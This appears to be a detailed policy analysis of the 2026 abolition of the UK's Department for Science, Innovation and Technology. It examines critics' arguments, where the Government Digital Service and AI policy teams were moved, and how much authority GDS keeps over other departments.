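Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, gave some on-the-record support to the unnamed sources who told City AM that the decision began in the Cabinet Office. He said that moving GDS to DSIT in 2024 had taken a central function out of the centre, that senior civil servants had "always been a bit annoyed about that", and that "it came from the cabinet secretary". By "it" he seems to have meant the decision to abolish DSIT, but the quotation is too short to be sure. His past work for DSIT may also have biased him, and he did not tell City AM how he knew.

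The outcome only partly fits his account. The Cabinet Office gained much of the work on AI, but it did not get back GDS, whose loss its officials may have resented, and it also gave up digital identity policy to DCMS. Nor was a wish to strengthen the centre necessarily a grab for power. The Institute for Government had recommended something like the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in 2024, and its chief executive called the decision "long overdue".

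### Why GDS went to DCMS

The official case includes no reason for putting a team that builds services for the whole of government in the department for culture and sport. Ministers wrote in the fact sheet that culture and technology are "inseparable" and that DCMS would continue to modernise public services through GDS. The first claim could justify putting almost any technology team in DCMS, and the second only describes what GDS will do there. One peer told Anderson that GDS "should obviously be in the Cabinet Office" and, in the same intervention, asked two questions about sovereign AI. She answered the questions about AI but did not mention GDS.

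Precedent offers only limited support for the transfers to DCMS. ITPro's *Prime minister strips government data function from GDS* reports that Theresa May moved responsibility for data policy and data sharing from the Cabinet Office to DCMS but left GDS where it was. Computer Weekly saw "little logic" in the July transfers except that DCMS had previously owned some of the policies. DCMS had not previously been responsible for GDS.

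Ministers could have made a better case. DCMS was getting digital identity, digital inclusion, telecoms and cyber security, all of which GDS needs for people to use its services easily and safely. BIST was already absorbing most of DSIT's budget. Burnham also wanted to "slim down the centre of government", and adding a large operational team would have made the Cabinet Office bigger.

The last of these reasons is the weakest. On the same day, Burnham gave the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI adoption across the civil service, on the grounds that the work was urgent and concerned every department. GDS's work also concerns every department. He also created the OneGov Delivery Agency, within the Cabinet Office's group of organisations, to run operational services at arm's length from ministers. Its responsibilities include civil service recruitment, pensions, security vetting and the Government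 Car Service. GOV.UK and One Login would have fitted there at least as well as in DCMS, which is responsible for museums and sport. Ministers have not explained why they chose DCMS.

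## The case against it from Computer Weekly, the Institute for Government and the tech industry

Most of the critics wrote in the second half of July, before ministers had said where many teams would go. Nobody had yet dealt with the new departments, so the critics were predicting harm. They agreed that closing DSIT was a mistake but differed on what had been good about it.

### A news analysis and a harsher editorial

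Computer Weekly's analysis mainly describes who took over which responsibilities, and its sharpest judgements come from people outside government. Tom Skinner, defending a department where he had been a special adviser (a political appointee who advises ministers), had written before the decision that scrapping DSIT "would be an act of national self-harm". He credited it with the Sovereign AI Unit and the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding AI. He argued that officials do better work when a subject has its own department and secretary of state, because they can pursue clear goals away from day-to-day politics. The Sovereign AI Unit has since moved to BIST, where its progress will be a fair test of his argument.

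Donna Phillips of the Royal Statistical Society welcomed Narayan's promotion but told the magazine she feared that moving AI from the science department to the business department would disrupt work on regulation and governance. That move mostly did not happen. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office instead, and by September Narayan was answering MPs about AI regulation from there. Phillips's worry about lost momentum also applies to a move to the Cabinet Office.

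Tom Hollywood, a senior director at the consultancy DGA Group, was the most pessimistic of the three. He thought technology companies could only read the reorganisation as a sign that the government was giving them lower priority. He expected slower policymaking, expertise spread more thinly and more officials for companies to deal with. His greater worry was that the country might lose the institutions that had let it respond quickly to AI.

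The magazine's reporter was more cautious, accepting that AI might now be on a stronger footing but pointing out that DSIT had also worked on cyber security, quantum technology and semiconductors. The reporter also described DSIT as having "clout" at home and abroad, just after noting that it had at times struggled to win other departments' support. The reporter ended by asking whether digital government would end or emerge stronger, which was a reasonable question to leave open in the first week.

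Computer Weekly's editor wrote that Burnham had "significantly downgraded the importance of technology in his government". He pointed to the name of the new business department, which took "science" and "innovation" from DSIT but left out "technology". He described Narayan's place in Cabinet as a chair at the edge of the room, and called the arrangements for AI "a bit of a sop", saying they lacked the resources and institutions to push a consistent policy across Whitehall.

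Yet the same editor conceded that DSIT had never worked as a coherent department. He also thought it was too close to the big American technology companies, and wanted ministers to spend more time with the IT chiefs who deploy AI in ordinary businesses. He even saw a possible benefit if GDS's identity products lost priority, because private British providers would then have room to establish a market.

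After those concessions, his defence of DSIT rests largely on symbolism. He wrote that it was valuable "simply because it existed", as proof that the government took technology seriously. That signal can matter to investors and to people considering government jobs. But the loss is narrower than his headline, "Digital downgrade", suggests, because by his own account the department Burnham closed was working badly.

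### Closing a department that had just settled

The Institute for Government's defence is about how the department worked. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argued that Sunak had grouped related subjects sensibly and that businesses and scientists had welcomed the result. She admitted that DSIT at first struggled to influence other departments, and that taking on GDS had brought more reorganisation and trouble filling senior posts. But she wrote that DSIT had come through that period by 2026, and that Burnham was restarting the process just as the earlier effort might have paid off. She argued that if he doubted DSIT could do its job, he should have given it "the backing it needed".

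Her argument depends on DSIT having settled down, and the evidence for that is mixed. Onwurah's committee found in June 2026 that delays from the 2024 move were still holding back the digital blueprint. *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled*, a Computer Weekly opinion piece by a member of the House of Lords, reports that Laura Gilbert, who used to run the Incubator for AI, said staff caught up in that move had finally switched to new laptops in the week of the breakup. Gilbert's remark supports Dunlop's complaint about the timing, but it also means that the last reorganisation took two years, which reflects poorly on the department that carried it out.

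"Backing" is also harder to supply than it sounds. The prime minister who named DSIT the digital centre of government formally supported it, but still took digital identity policy away from it. A department that relies on the prime minister's personal support is vulnerable whenever the prime minister changes. Dunlop recognised that this is equally true of Burnham's design, and pointed out that three departments, all with wider briefs than DSIT had, would find it harder to coordinate than one.

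Dunlop was less convinced than many critics that this work belongs at the centre of government. She pointed out that GDS had struggled to transform other departments even from inside the Cabinet Office, so giving the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI adoption guarantees little. She called the change a mistake but did not ask Burnham to reverse it. She said it was "done now" and urged him to make responsibilities clearer if he wanted the new structure to last.

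### The industry letter and the reaction after it

In their open letter, techUK and Startup Coalition tried to stop the change before Burnham took office. The signatories, Julian David for techUK and Dom Hallas for Startup Coalition, called abolition "the wrong change at the wrong time". They argued that DSIT worked because it put researchers, AI specialists, innovators and policymakers in one department. This gave companies "a single front door" and a champion in the Cabinet, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. They warned that a breakup would slow the AI Security Institute, the Sovereign AI Fund, GDS and UKRI. ITPro reported that techUK also called the plan a "terrible signal" to an industry that it said was growing by 10% a year.

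David and Hallas were responding to a different plan from the one Burnham carried out. The Financial Times had reported that technology policy would go to a larger business department. A Labour source told the newspaper that DSIT "needs to be mainstreamed" and had not been "firing on all cylinders", according to Electronic Specifier's *Andy Burnham scraps DSIT in department shakeup*. Burnham instead split the four bodies named in the letter between three departments, and only UKRI and the Sovereign AI Fund stayed together. Companies that wanted a single point of contact got a worse result than the merger they had opposed, but the split may have been better for those that cared most about AI, because AI strategy moved closer to the prime minister.

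After the government confirmed the change, Hallas told City AM that abolishing DSIT was "clearly a bad thing", but that if anyone in Cabinet could make up for it, it would be Narayan, who he said understood startups better than anyone else in government. He acknowledged that AI policy was moving towards the centre of government, but doubted whether three departments could deliver what one had been responsible for, when technology would have to compete for ministers' attention in each of the larger ones.

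The Entrepreneurs Network's *Dissecting DSIT* was similarly critical, reporting that almost everyone saw the breakup as a blow to Britain's ability to deliver technology policy and that the abolition had blindsided lobby groups. But the think tank was pleased about Narayan, whom it described as a friend of the organisation, Reynolds's return to the business department, and the AI Taskforce, which the government had modelled on Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce. Groups like these need good relations with ministers, so their praise for individuals is weak evidence of their views. Criticising the new prime minister's first big decision could have harmed those relations, so the criticism probably reflects what they really thought.

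Several well-known figures in the industry agreed with the letter. Times Higher Education reported that Matt Clifford, who had advised Sunak and Starmer on AI, called abolition "a big mistake" because it would tie up the most senior science and technology officials at a critical time. In Burnham's home region, Prolific North's *‘Wrong move at the wrong time’* reported that technology leaders were worried about a loss of focus, although he had promised to make technology central to his plans to "rewire Britain".

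Barney Hussey-Yeo, founder of the financial app Cleo, made a less convincing objection. He told UKTN, in *UK tech industry warns Burnham against scrapping DSIT* (2026), that Britain's scientific strength was a major advantage and that turning it into economic power was "DSIT's job". Ministers describe BIST's job in almost the same words, so someone who shares his aim could just as easily support putting science in the business department.

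Business opinion was more favourable outside the technology sector. The Institute of Directors' *After DSIT*, by Erin Young, its head of technology policy, found "understandable logic" in the new arrangements. Young argued that new technology helps the economy only when firms of every kind adopt it, and that a department for all business might do more for them than one focused on technology companies. She also thought the change might bring forward the cross-sector AI rules that many firms want before they trust the technology. For BCS, Bill Mitchell called a Cabinet-level AI minister "an overdue recognition" of AI's importance. He said redistributing DSIT's work could succeed if, among other conditions, researchers, industry and investors worked together more closely and science did not become "a junior partner".

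These differences follow the interests of those involved. Companies that sell technology lost a department focused mainly on their sector, while those that only use it lost much less and may gain if BIST treats technology as part of its work on trade, investment and growth.

### What companies expect to change

The "front door" meant that a company could take most technology questions to officials who answered to the same secretary of state. An AI company might need to discuss safety tests, public investment, data protection and online safety. In June 2026 DSIT handled all four. Now the company would go to the Cabinet Office about safety tests, to BIST about investment, and to DCMS about the other two. The technology consultant Rachel Coldicutt told Ball that people working in technology policy would need to speak to "three times as many people" and rebuild their relationships from scratch.

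In the week of the breakup, BCS was launching the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, a government-backed scheme to make AI auditing a recognised profession. BCS was leading the scheme but was still waiting to hear which department would be responsible for it.

Companies also expect decisions to take longer. A secretary of state can settle a disagreement between teams in one department, but if the teams are in different departments, their ministers have to negotiate, and the dispute may go to the prime minister. The peer who wrote Computer Weekly's opinion piece cited digital infrastructure and public investment in British AI as an example. DSIT oversaw both, but ministers with different incentives now have to coordinate them. Critics told Howse and Figueiredo that legislation and its implementation could stall.

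The fear about expertise is harder to test. The Institute of Directors noted that DSIT had brought specialists from industry into one organisation. A team keeps its knowledge when it moves, but members may leave during the upheaval, and those who stay can no longer easily consult former colleagues who have gone to another department. Young listed lost institutional knowledge among the hidden costs but gave no figures, as it was too early for any.

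DSIT was never quite the single front door that the industry letter implied. Two important bodies were outside it throughout: Skills England, which works on AI skills and is part of the Department for Work and Pensions, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In one respect, the breakup simplified matters, because a British AI company raising money abroad can now deal with the same department about public investment and about the security checks on its foreign investors. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, the Investment Security Unit, which administers the law allowing ministers to block investments on national security grounds, moved from the Cabinet Office to BIST.

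The largest AI companies will probably cope best with the breakup. On 13 October representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave evidence to the Commons committee that scrutinises BIST, including on how they work with the AI Security Institute (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Companies this large employ people to follow changes in Whitehall, and ministers want to hear from them however departments are organised. A startup with ten employees has more to lose from no longer having an obvious department to contact.

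Smaller companies' complaints also reached Parliament on 15 September, when Onwurah's committee called Hallas as a witness, along with Gilbert, who now works on AI at the Tony Blair Institute. According to the committee's page, *Machinery of Government changes*, the session was to examine the effect of splitting DSIT's work between departments, including on AI policy. Gilbert had complained in July that ministers had repeated what the previous two governments did "to the exact same people", without asking what had failed before or consulting people with technical expertise. The Institute of Directors also found it unclear whom the government had consulted.

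### Overloaded departments

Within about a week of the breakup, Onwurah warned that the departments receiving DSIT's work "may lack capacity" to give it enough attention, and that the reorganisation would take time and resources away from policy in fast-moving fields, according to Civil Service World. She deserves to be taken seriously as a former technology professional and a Labour MP criticising a Labour prime minister. She also had a stake, since abolishing DSIT was about to leave her committee without a department to scrutinise.

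Ministers' time is a bigger constraint than the number of officials, because teams generally moved with their work. Nandy is also responsible for football, gambling, museums and the BBC, as Koopman pointed out, and any of these can take up a minister's week without warning. The former DSIT adviser Ben Johnson made the same point about BIST, telling City AM that science would have to compete there with workers' rights, steel and industrial strategy, and was "just not going to get a look-in".

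Universities also feared competition for money. Vivienne Stern, the chief executive of Universities UK, warned that a business department would face "immense pressure" to shift research funding towards the priorities of the day, Times Higher Education reported. One person quoted in Times Higher Education's *Universities ‘unloved’ by new government as No 10 confirms roles* took the opposite view, that DSIT had been "too small a department to be taken really seriously". Both views may be right, because the head of a large department can win more arguments in Cabinet but has less time to decide what to argue for on science.

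### Refocusing DSIT instead

James Plunkett, who works on public service reform at the consultancy Kinship Works, offered the most developed alternative. In *Don’t scrap DSIT*, Plunkett (2026) called abolition a bad idea containing a good one. He wanted Burnham to keep the department's digital teams together and use them to advance Burnham's main cause of moving power from Whitehall to the regions.

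Plunkett's argument started with the technology councils use. Most councils depend on old, outsourced IT systems that they struggle to change and cannot afford to replace with new ones they build themselves. Giving a council more powers does little if its systems cannot share data or support a new service. He therefore wanted central government to build shared tools, such as those for checking identity, taking payments and exchanging data, and to let councils and companies create their own services with them, as India had done on a national scale.

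Under his plan, GDS Local, the GDS team that works with councils, would double in size, and a sister team would do similar work with NHS organisations. The Treasury would fund shared digital systems as it funds roads and railways. DSIT would become a "Department for Science, Digital and Local Innovation", while the parts that deal mainly with industry could go to an industry ministry. He insisted that AI and GDS should stay together.

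Plunkett's proposal would have given Burnham part of what he wanted, because some of DSIT's work would have gone to a department much like BIST. That makes it more persuasive than a simple defence of the old arrangement, and it fits Burnham's stated aims better than moving GDS to DCMS does.

The proposal has two weaknesses. Plunkett assumed that the government would lose 18 months to reorganising the digital teams but did not explain the figure, and his own plan would also have required moving staff and budgets. A smaller department might also have had even less influence over the rest of Whitehall. He answered that digital work needs its own seat in the Cabinet because it is now so political and so easily blocked by other departments. That argument is strong, but DSIT had a Cabinet seat for two years and still struggled to get other departments to cooperate.

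### Was technology downgraded?

The absence of "digital" from BIST's name is the weakest evidence for a downgrade. The word returned to DCMS's name on the same day, and in *Machinery of Government changes* ministers gave BIST the task of connecting the country's "science and technology base" to businesses and workers. Names influence how outsiders see a department, but outsiders can't tell from BIST's name what it spends or decides.

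The loss of a secretary of state is more serious. Until July, a full member of the Cabinet had technology as her main responsibility. Reynolds and Nandy are full members, but technology is one of many subjects they cover. Narayan works only on AI and is not a full member. Liz Kendall outranked him and was also responsible for AI, so when Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* described his appointment as AI's "highest seat in British government history", that was true only of posts dedicated to AI. The Institute of Directors noted that Narayan also lacks the budget and staff that a department would give him to carry out his decisions.

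There is little sign so far of a downgrade in funding. The previous government committed a record £86 billion to public research and development from 2026-27 to 2029-30, including almost £4 billion for six frontier technologies, according to techUK (2026). Burnham inherited that commitment, so it reflects Starmer's priorities more than his own. Burnham's government has confirmed UKRI's budget for the first of the four years. A better test will come when ministers have to find savings and Reynolds has to choose between research and his department's other demands.

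Burnham's agenda also supports the critics' case. Ball listed Burnham's priorities as the cost of living, regional power and social care, whereas Starmer had repeatedly tied his plans for economic growth to AI. In September, Research Agenda reported that Burnham had abolished the Cabinet committee on digital and technology. This is better evidence than anything Computer Weekly's editor had in July, because ministers use Cabinet committees to settle disagreements between departments, and the breakup had just created more of those disagreements.

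The editor's verdict does not fit AI, which has a minister who covers nothing else, a taskforce in the prime minister's office and, since October, a long-term inquiry by the Commons committee that scrutinises BIST. The verdict is premature for research and fits digital government best. GDS has moved from a department that existed largely to promote technology to one with many other concerns, and the minister who speaks for AI in Cabinet is not responsible for GDS.

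## Whether GDS can change other departments from inside DCMS

GDS runs few of the services people use. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) collects tax and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits, and each has its own ministers, budget and computer systems. GDS can build a better login or write a better standard, but the public gains little until departments like these adopt it. The obvious objection to putting GDS in DCMS is that a department for culture and sport has no power over these departments.

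How much that matters depends on how much influence GDS had over other departments before. It has relied on five main levers, which several organisations have controlled.

| Lever | In the Cabinet Office | In DSIT | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of digital spending | GDS, then CDDO from 2021 | CDDO, then GDS from 2025 until the controls ended on 1 April 2026 | Departments, with the Treasury deciding exceptional cases |
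| Service Standard and assessments | GDS, then CDDO from 2021 | CDDO, then GDS from 2025 | GDS in DCMS, with departments doing most of the checking |
| Shared platforms | GDS | GDS | GDS in DCMS |
| Monitoring of ring-fenced budgets | Began later | GDS and the Treasury | GDS in DCMS and the Treasury |
| Leadership of the digital and data profession | GDS, then the head of CDDO | Interim chief digital officer, then Emran Mian | Susannah Storey |

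By the time Burnham took office, GDS had already lost the strongest of these levers, the power to stop other departments spending money.

### How GDS lost the spend controls

The Cabinet Office gained powers over other departments' IT contracts in 2010, and its minister, Francis Maude, reinforced them in 2012, according to Computer Weekly. Departments could ignore advice from GDS, but they then needed its approval for their largest contracts.

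GDS began to loosen the controls while it was still in the Cabinet Office. In March 2017 it was testing a system in which departments listed their planned spending for the next 15 months and GDS intervened only where necessary. Civil Service World reported that the Cabinet Office later adopted this system everywhere and that departments could largely approve routine projects themselves. GDS's *We're improving the digital and IT spend controls process* (2018) presented the change as a partnership with departments rather than something "dictated by the centre of government". CDDO took over the controls in 2021 and loosened them further. Its sixth version of the rules, explained in *Understanding the new digital and technology spend controls* (2024), simplified how spending requests were assessed and included a scheme called "earned autonomy".

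GDS regained the digital spend controls under the 2025 blueprint but kept them for little more than a year. The Office for Value for Money, a Treasury unit, argued in *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* that the centre of government should set good rules and stop "micro-managing the decisions of those closest to delivery", so that departments could make everyday decisions and answer for them. The government removed the controls on 1 April 2026, nearly four months before it moved GDS to DCMS.

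Under the new system, set out in GDS's *Digital Assurance Playbook* (2026), departments must keep a list, visible to GDS and the Treasury, of every digital project that may cost more than £5 million over its lifetime. In 2018 they had to list digital spending above £100,000. Most projects now need only the department's own approval. A project goes to the Treasury if it exceeds the department's spending limit, or if the Treasury considers it novel, contentious or likely to set an expensive precedent. *Getting approval to spend money on a service* (2026) gives the example of a department that wants to use AI but has no experts of its own. The Chief Secretary to the Treasury, a minister, makes the final decision on these projects. GDS can question and advise on them, but it cannot approve or refuse them.

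DCMS's September chart has no spend controls team because there were no longer any digital spend controls to run. The strategy and assurance team can only advise. This weakens one argument for returning GDS to the Cabinet Office, since the move alone would not have restored GDS's old power. For that, the Treasury would need to change the rules.

The case for the new system is reasonable. Central approval of each purchase takes time, and HMRC officials know their department's systems better than GDS officials do. But GDS warned that project teams might think the end of spend controls also meant the end of independent checks, and it had to rely on departments to correct that misunderstanding.

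### Standards without the money behind them

The Service Standard is a common set of requirements for government services, and GDS's Service Manual explains how to meet them. In a service assessment, reviewers check a service still in development against the standard. The manual's principles cover both public websites and systems that only civil servants use.

Until the end of March 2026, a project above the spending threshold had to do well in checks like these to get central approval. Departments can still require a good result before giving their own approval, but GDS no longer requires it. If a team departs from a cross-government standard, officials in its own department ask why and tell GDS if they think it necessary. Some requirements, such as making websites accessible to disabled people, are legal duties regardless of who checks them.

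Departments will therefore check their projects in different ways. The Ministry of Justice has designed three checkpoints, the last of which operates continuously. HMRC's digital assurance team hopes to catch projects at a design committee that sometimes discusses them before they have an outline business case. Both look like serious attempts to replace the old controls, but GDS chose them as examples of good practice, so they are a poor guide to what other departments are doing.

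### Platforms that departments have to want

GDS has kept its shared platforms through every reorganisation. Ian Murray told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that One Login had more than 13 million users by November 2025. One Login's growth depends on other public bodies adopting it for sign-in. Companies House, which keeps the register of companies, had begun using it for identity checks, and one MP complained that the process had repeatedly rejected him. Murray admitted that his own check had failed because of how Edinburgh numbers its tenement flats.

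Failures like these give a large department a reason to keep its own system. GDS's earlier identity service, GOV.UK Verify, never became the single login for government, and HMRC kept using its own, the Government Gateway. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed Verify among government technology projects with "mixed results". GDS ran Verify from the Cabinet Office, so being at the centre of government was not enough to make HMRC rely on the service.

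GDS also has little money to persuade departments with. Murray said its budget for the spending review period was £1.2 billion, while Emily Middleton put the total for digital modernisation across government at £20 billion. When MPs asked who would pay for digital ID, Murray said that departments using it would have to contribute. Kit Malthouse, a former Cabinet minister, objected that a home secretary might refuse to take the money from policing. Murray answered that digital ID was a priority for the prime minister, a status that few GDS projects can have.

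Joint buying may be an easier way to win cooperation. Middleton says central government spends about £1 billion a year on cloud computing through many separate contracts and does not get the value it should. The Digital Commercial Centre of Excellence, part of her group at DCMS, was created to negotiate such purchases once for many departments. If it can offer HMRC a cheaper contract, HMRC has a reason to accept it, whichever department GDS belongs to.

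### Watching budgets with the Treasury

GDS checked departments' digital spending plans for the 2025 spending review, which set their budgets. It then worked with the Treasury to ring-fence money for cyber security and replacing outdated systems, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025). The two were also working on ways to measure what the protected programmes achieved.

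This arrangement is now probably GDS's strongest way to influence other departments, because the Treasury controls the money and its authority does not depend on which department GDS is in. The arrangement could also survive a change of minister more easily than the group of three ministers Peter Kyle relied on.

But GDS and the Treasury lack good information about digital spending. Mian postponed the deadlines for tracking money for outdated systems, from January to May 2026, and for measuring the cost of those systems, from January to June. In October the government told MPs that its financial systems could not produce annual figures for departments' spending on digital transformation. Without such figures, GDS can monitor the programmes it has ring-fenced but will find it hard to challenge a department's total digital spending.

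### What Susannah Storey's appointment adds

A week before DSIT closed, Mian (2026) told the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, that the head of the digital and data profession has more influence than the title suggests. He chaired a committee of senior digital officials from other departments and attended a regular meeting of departmental heads under the cabinet secretary. GDS also reviewed each department's progress every six months, and permanent secretaries took part in these Digital Business Reviews. Middleton had told MPs that a permanent secretary chaired the reviews to give them "clout".

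The system still depended on persuasion. Mian wrote that departments decided their own digital objectives and investments. He said that if a department made too little progress, GDS might offer more support or strengthen its checks, and the government might consider further measures, but he did not mention any penalty.

An earlier exchange with the same committee shows how limited this could be. MPs had wanted the government to write digital responsibilities into the appointment letters of the most senior officials in every department. Mian told them that GDS had helped to add digital risk to the letters for major projects, and he treated the recommendation as closed. GDS was in DSIT at the time, with a permanent secretary in charge of the profession, yet PublicTechnology reported that Mian left departments to decide how to apply the recommendation and that GDS was "not monitoring compliance".

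Storey succeeded Mian two weeks after the breakup. According to Markson, she was director general for digital and media at DCMS from 2019 to 2023, then briefly held a digital technology and telecoms post at DSIT before returning to run DCMS in June 2023. She knows the subject better than one might expect of the head of a culture department, and arguably better than Mian did when he took the job. But her experience is mainly in policy, and GDS's hardest work is getting other departments to rebuild services and replace old systems.

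Mian was also a permanent secretary, so Storey's appointment preserves GDS's access to the heads of other departments but does not extend it. It is unclear whether she took over everything he did. Mian described himself as head of the government's digital and data "function", a wider role that included the performance reviews, while GDS's announcement made Storey head of the profession. The difference may only be loose wording, since Markson used the narrower title for both of them.

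GDS still has no single chief below her, and both its directors general were interim when she took over the profession. By mid-October, Middleton's official biography, *Emily Middleton*, had dropped "interim" from her current title. A permanent appointment would help, because officials in other departments have less reason to accommodate someone who may soon leave.

### Was GDS stronger in the Cabinet Office?

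In June 2026, Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee argued that the digital centre belonged in the Cabinet Office because every department and public body now depends on digital technology. But the committee judged another move unrealistic, so it wanted the government to "empower GDS to deliver" from DSIT under clear political and technical leadership, Civil Service World reported. The committee wanted GDS to make every department disclose its digital spending each year and report its progress against a common set of measures.

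Seven weeks later Burnham moved GDS anyway. He accepted the disruption the MPs had wanted to avoid, but did not put GDS in the department they thought could make best use of it.

Murray, now a minister at DCMS, had made a similar argument for the Cabinet Office. When MPs asked in November 2025 why it had taken charge of digital ID, he called the Cabinet Office "the overarching Department for the whole of Government". He was defending a decision about one project, but his reasoning applies equally to GDS, which needs cooperation from every department.

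But the period after Maude left in 2015 supports Dunlop's objection that GDS had struggled in the Cabinet Office too. Kevin Cunnington, who came from DWP, ran GDS for most of the next four years and gave departments more freedom over their spending. In 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee found that digital government had lost momentum since Maude's departure. It criticised a lack of political leadership and said that GDS lacked authority and its role had become unclear, according to UKAuthority's *MPs call for shake up in digital government*. Computer Weekly reported that the MPs wanted every department to have a minister championing digital work by the end of that year, so they evidently did not think GDS could push departments hard enough by itself.

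GDS was in the same department before and after 2015, so its location cannot explain the decline. A change in political support explains it better, though probably not fully. Oliver Dowden, then the Cabinet Office minister responsible for GDS, told MPs that government had completed the simplest parts of digital reform and that old systems were holding back the rest, according to ITPro's *Government 'must focus on replacing legacy IT systems'*. Even a minister as forceful as Maude would have found it harder to replace a benefits system than to close hundreds of websites.

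Theresa May's transfer of data policy to DCMS in 2018 split responsibility for digital government between DCMS and the Cabinet Office. When the Science and Technology Committee took evidence on digital government, it had to question officials from DCMS, GDS and DWP together, then ministers from both DCMS and the Cabinet Office. In July 2020, about two years after the transfer, Boris Johnson returned responsibility for the government's own use of data to the Cabinet Office and left DCMS with data policy for the wider economy.

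Johnson's decision suggests that DCMS is better suited to making policy for industry than to changing how other departments work. But it is only one case, and DCMS never had GDS's engineers, platforms or network of officials in other departments. Storey ran digital and media policy at DCMS when the data work left, so she has seen how easily a prime minister can take such responsibilities back to the centre of government.

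Dunlop's point and the committee's are compatible. GDS was most powerful when it was in the Cabinet Office, could refuse spending and had a determined minister behind it. By 2018 it was still in the Cabinet Office but had lost much of its spending control and ministerial support. Being in DCMS doesn't guarantee GDS any of these advantages, but neither did being in DSIT in July 2026. GDS has therefore probably lost less authority than critics of the move feared. The greater loss may be that Burnham didn't move GDS back beside the prime minister when he reorganised the centre of government.

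### The government's reply and the signs to watch

On 22 October, three months after the original deadline, the committee, by then called the Science and Technology Committee, described the government's response to its June report. According to the committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the government did not explain how it would provide clear leadership for digital transformation, and did not engage with the recommendation for a chief digital officer at permanent secretary level. It also declined to name the departments that had not yet adopted basic practices for protecting data. Publishing those names would have taken little effort and given GDS a way to embarrass the slowest departments.

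Onwurah, a critic of the breakup, said the abolition of DSIT had "only highlighted concerns" about who was responsible, and asked the government to reconsider. She had good reason to complain on this point. Storey had been in post for more than two months, so ministers could at least have told MPs whether they expected her to do the job of a chief digital officer.

The response was more encouraging on outdated systems. The government promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce to modernise them across government. If GDS leads the taskforce and can influence departments' budgets, it will have authority it lacked in DSIT. If the Cabinet Office or the Treasury leads it and only consults GDS, that will suggest ministers do not expect DCMS to direct other departments.

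Another test is whether digital leaders have seats on departments' executive committees and boards by December 2026, as Mian's department expected, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). Seats alone will not change much, but a digital director on HMRC's board can warn about a failing system before the department commits its money elsewhere.

The Digital Business Reviews will also help show whether GDS can influence other departments. Mian intended to publish more detailed performance data once it was reliable enough to compare departments. If Storey publishes results that name the weakest departments, she will be using one of the few forms of pressure GDS can apply without the Treasury. If other permanent secretaries start sending deputies to the reviews, GDS will have lost influence, though outsiders may never hear about it.

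The spending review planned for 2027 will be the most important test of GDS's authority over other departments. Departments will have to show their digital plans early, and GDS has said it will check whether their project lists include the work promised in the government's digital roadmap. An incomplete list from HMRC or DWP would be a bad sign. The clearest evidence of authority would be a large department changing a project it wanted because GDS objected and the Treasury agreed with GDS.

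## Whether AI and digital government can be run from separate departments

GDS's limited authority is a problem for AI too, because most of the civil servants who might use an AI tool work for departments it cannot instruct. Burnham made the Cabinet Office, which is closer to the prime minister, responsible for spreading AI. But the people who build the tools, and those who work on the data and systems the tools need, seem to have moved to DCMS.

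### Who leads on AI adoption

The Cabinet Office formally leads on AI adoption. *Machinery of Government changes* gives it the lead "across the Civil Service" and, in the next sentence, moves responsibility for "public sector AI adoption" there too. The second remit is far larger because the public sector includes councils and the NHS. The Cabinet Office used this wider remit two days later, when it announced that the AI Taskforce would lead on adoption across the public sector.

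DCMS also appears to be responsible for public sector AI adoption, which would give two departments the same job. Its September chart places the government's chief AI officer in GDS, under Emily Middleton. Her official biography still listed "the public sector adoption of AI" among her duties after an update on 14 October.

The biography is weaker evidence than it looks. In the data behind the Government Digital Service page on GOV.UK, this wording matches the description of Middleton's old post at DSIT, and the description of her new post is blank. Officials probably changed her title in October without updating the rest. The same page still directed journalists to DSIT's press office four months after the department closed.

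The chart is harder to dismiss, because DCMS drew it up after the breakup. The government hired its first chief AI officer, Kalbir Sohi, in January 2026. His job was to oversee GDS's AI teams and lead the testing and scaling of AI across government, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government appoints first chief AI officer* (2026). If the post is now at DCMS, those teams probably are too.

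One of them is the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), which had about 60 staff in early July, most of them from outside the civil service, according to its *About us* page. Dunlop wrote that neither of Narayan's two departments has GDS or, therefore, i.AI. She was relying on the 2025 merger that put i.AI into GDS, so her article does not prove that i.AI stayed there. But ministers did not include i.AI in the AI work they moved to the Cabinet Office, so DCMS is its most likely home.

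Ministers have not publicly settled the overlap between the taskforce and GDS, and neither of the July announcements describes a division of work. One sensible division could have the taskforce choose priorities and press departments to act, while GDS builds tools and helps departments use them. GDS has meanwhile continued its own AI work. In September it wrote about using digital technology, data and AI to support devolution, and it planned a summit on the subject in Birmingham for 9 December.

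The boundary is awkward for tools such as GOV.UK Chat, which GDS built into the GOV.UK app in June (Trendall, 2026). The tool seems to fall within the taskforce's remit because it brings AI into a public service, but it is also part of GOV.UK, which GDS runs.

### How one tool gets into use

Consult, made by i.AI, helps officials analyse replies to public consultations. If the Department for Transport received 50,000 replies to a proposed change to the driving test, Consult would find the main themes and match each reply to them, leaving analysts more time for interpretation. According to AI Engineer's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI)*, an entry in a directory of AI organisations, departments had to join a waiting list for Consult in 2026, and the full launch across government was due in 2027.

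The AI Taskforce, in the Cabinet Office's part of government, can tell the Department for Transport that tools like Consult are a priority. But the engineers who would improve Consult and fix its faults work in i.AI, which is most likely at DCMS.

Transport then has to prepare its data. The replies may include web forms, emails and scanned letters, many with personal details. Transport is responsible for handling them properly, but the government's chief data officer, who works on data across departments, is in GDS at DCMS. The data protection regulator also comes under DCMS.

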